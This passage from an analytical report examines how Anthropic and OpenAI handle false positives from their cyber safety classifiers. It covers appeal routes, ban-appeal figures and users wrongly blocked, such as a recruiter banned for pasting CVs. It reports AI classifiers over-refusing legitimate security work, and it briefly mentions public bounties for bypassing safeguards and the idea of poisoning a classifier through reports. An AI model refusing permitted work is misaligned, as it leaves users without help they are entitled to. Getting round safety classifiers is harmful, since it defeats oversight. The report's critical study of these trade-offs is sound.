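| Block on an approved user's request | A form for suspected false positives | Contact support |
| Block on anyone else's request | Send general feedback or apply for verification | Rephrase or apply for verification |
| Rejected application | Apply again after seven days | Try again if the system offers it |
| Banned account | Appeal form | Appeal |

Anthropic's form for approved users is the best of these. In its September approval email, Anthropic promised that staff would review "the specific block" and use the report to refine the safeguards. A user first has to confirm that they are logged in to the right account and that the activity isn't prohibited. OpenAI asks approved users for the exact message, the time and a brief description with confidential details removed. Neither company appears to publish how long its reviews take or how many blocks it concludes were wrong.

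A review is unlikely to finish in time to help with the task that prompted it. If an engineer is repairing a server tonight, an answer next week helps only with future work.

The two companies treat rejected applicants differently. In July, when the programme had one level, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company expected to wrongly decline some eligible applications, and offered an appeal form. Under the October instructions, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

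In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a previously approved user described losing access in July because of a change to their payment plan. OpenAI's email told them to contact support if they thought there was an error, but support replied that it couldn't change the result. Attackers would probably try to deceive support staff who could grant access, so OpenAI has a reason to limit what those staff can do. But someone at the company needs to be able to correct mistakes.

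People who use a model through another company's product can have even less recourse. In *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that Claude had become almost unusable in Cursor, a code editor. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, which replied that it was still working on an application process and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic's October rules let users of such products apply for Defense or Red Team Access, but only with an enrolment link from the product's maker.

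#### Appeals against bans

Companies have published almost nothing about appeals against individual blocks, but Anthropic does publish figures on banned accounts. The newest come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the oldest from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025):

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
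| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Appeals have become much more common and much more likely to succeed. This may be because Anthropic was wrongly banning more people, reviewing appeals more carefully or clearing a backlog. The appeal totals cover all bans, not just those of security researchers.

The appeal figures give a rough idea of how many bans could be wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 0.4% as many. If every banned user had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, it would have overturned 1.2 million. The number of wrongful bans is probably much closer to 42,000, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and spammers can open new accounts instead. But some wrongly banned users will have moved to another company without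 appealing.

One OpenAI user's experience shows why the quality of reviews matters as well as their number. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs described pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT and losing the account for "Cyber Abuse". The CVs would naturally have described attack skills, since the jobs involved imitating attackers. OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would consider no further requests. The recruiter concluded from the standard wording that no person had read the appeal. That isn't certain, because staff also send standard replies, but the message gave no sign that anyone had considered the recruiter's explanation.

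#### Rewards for finding the other kind of error

Both companies put far more visible effort into finding false negatives than false positives. Before Fable 5's release, participants in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts to get past its safeguards over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found two narrow bypasses and no general one. Anthropic later opened another programme for reports of bypasses and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. In biology, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a general bypass to $50,000.

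For false positives, Anthropic has the form for approved users and an email address for feedback on its cyber safeguards. Neither company seems to pay for reports of wrong blocks, though someone who shows that the classifier missed an attack may get paid.

Some of that difference is justified. A general bypass is rare, could do great damage, and is easy to confirm by trying it. Wrong blocks are common, and a company often can't confirm that a block was wrong without knowing who sent the request. If the company paid for each report of a wrong block, people would submit thousands of trivial ones, and attackers could try to use reports to train the classifier to treat their requests as harmless. A company could avoid most of these problems by paying specialists to assemble ordinary requests from one field, such as driver development, and report which ones its classifier blocks.
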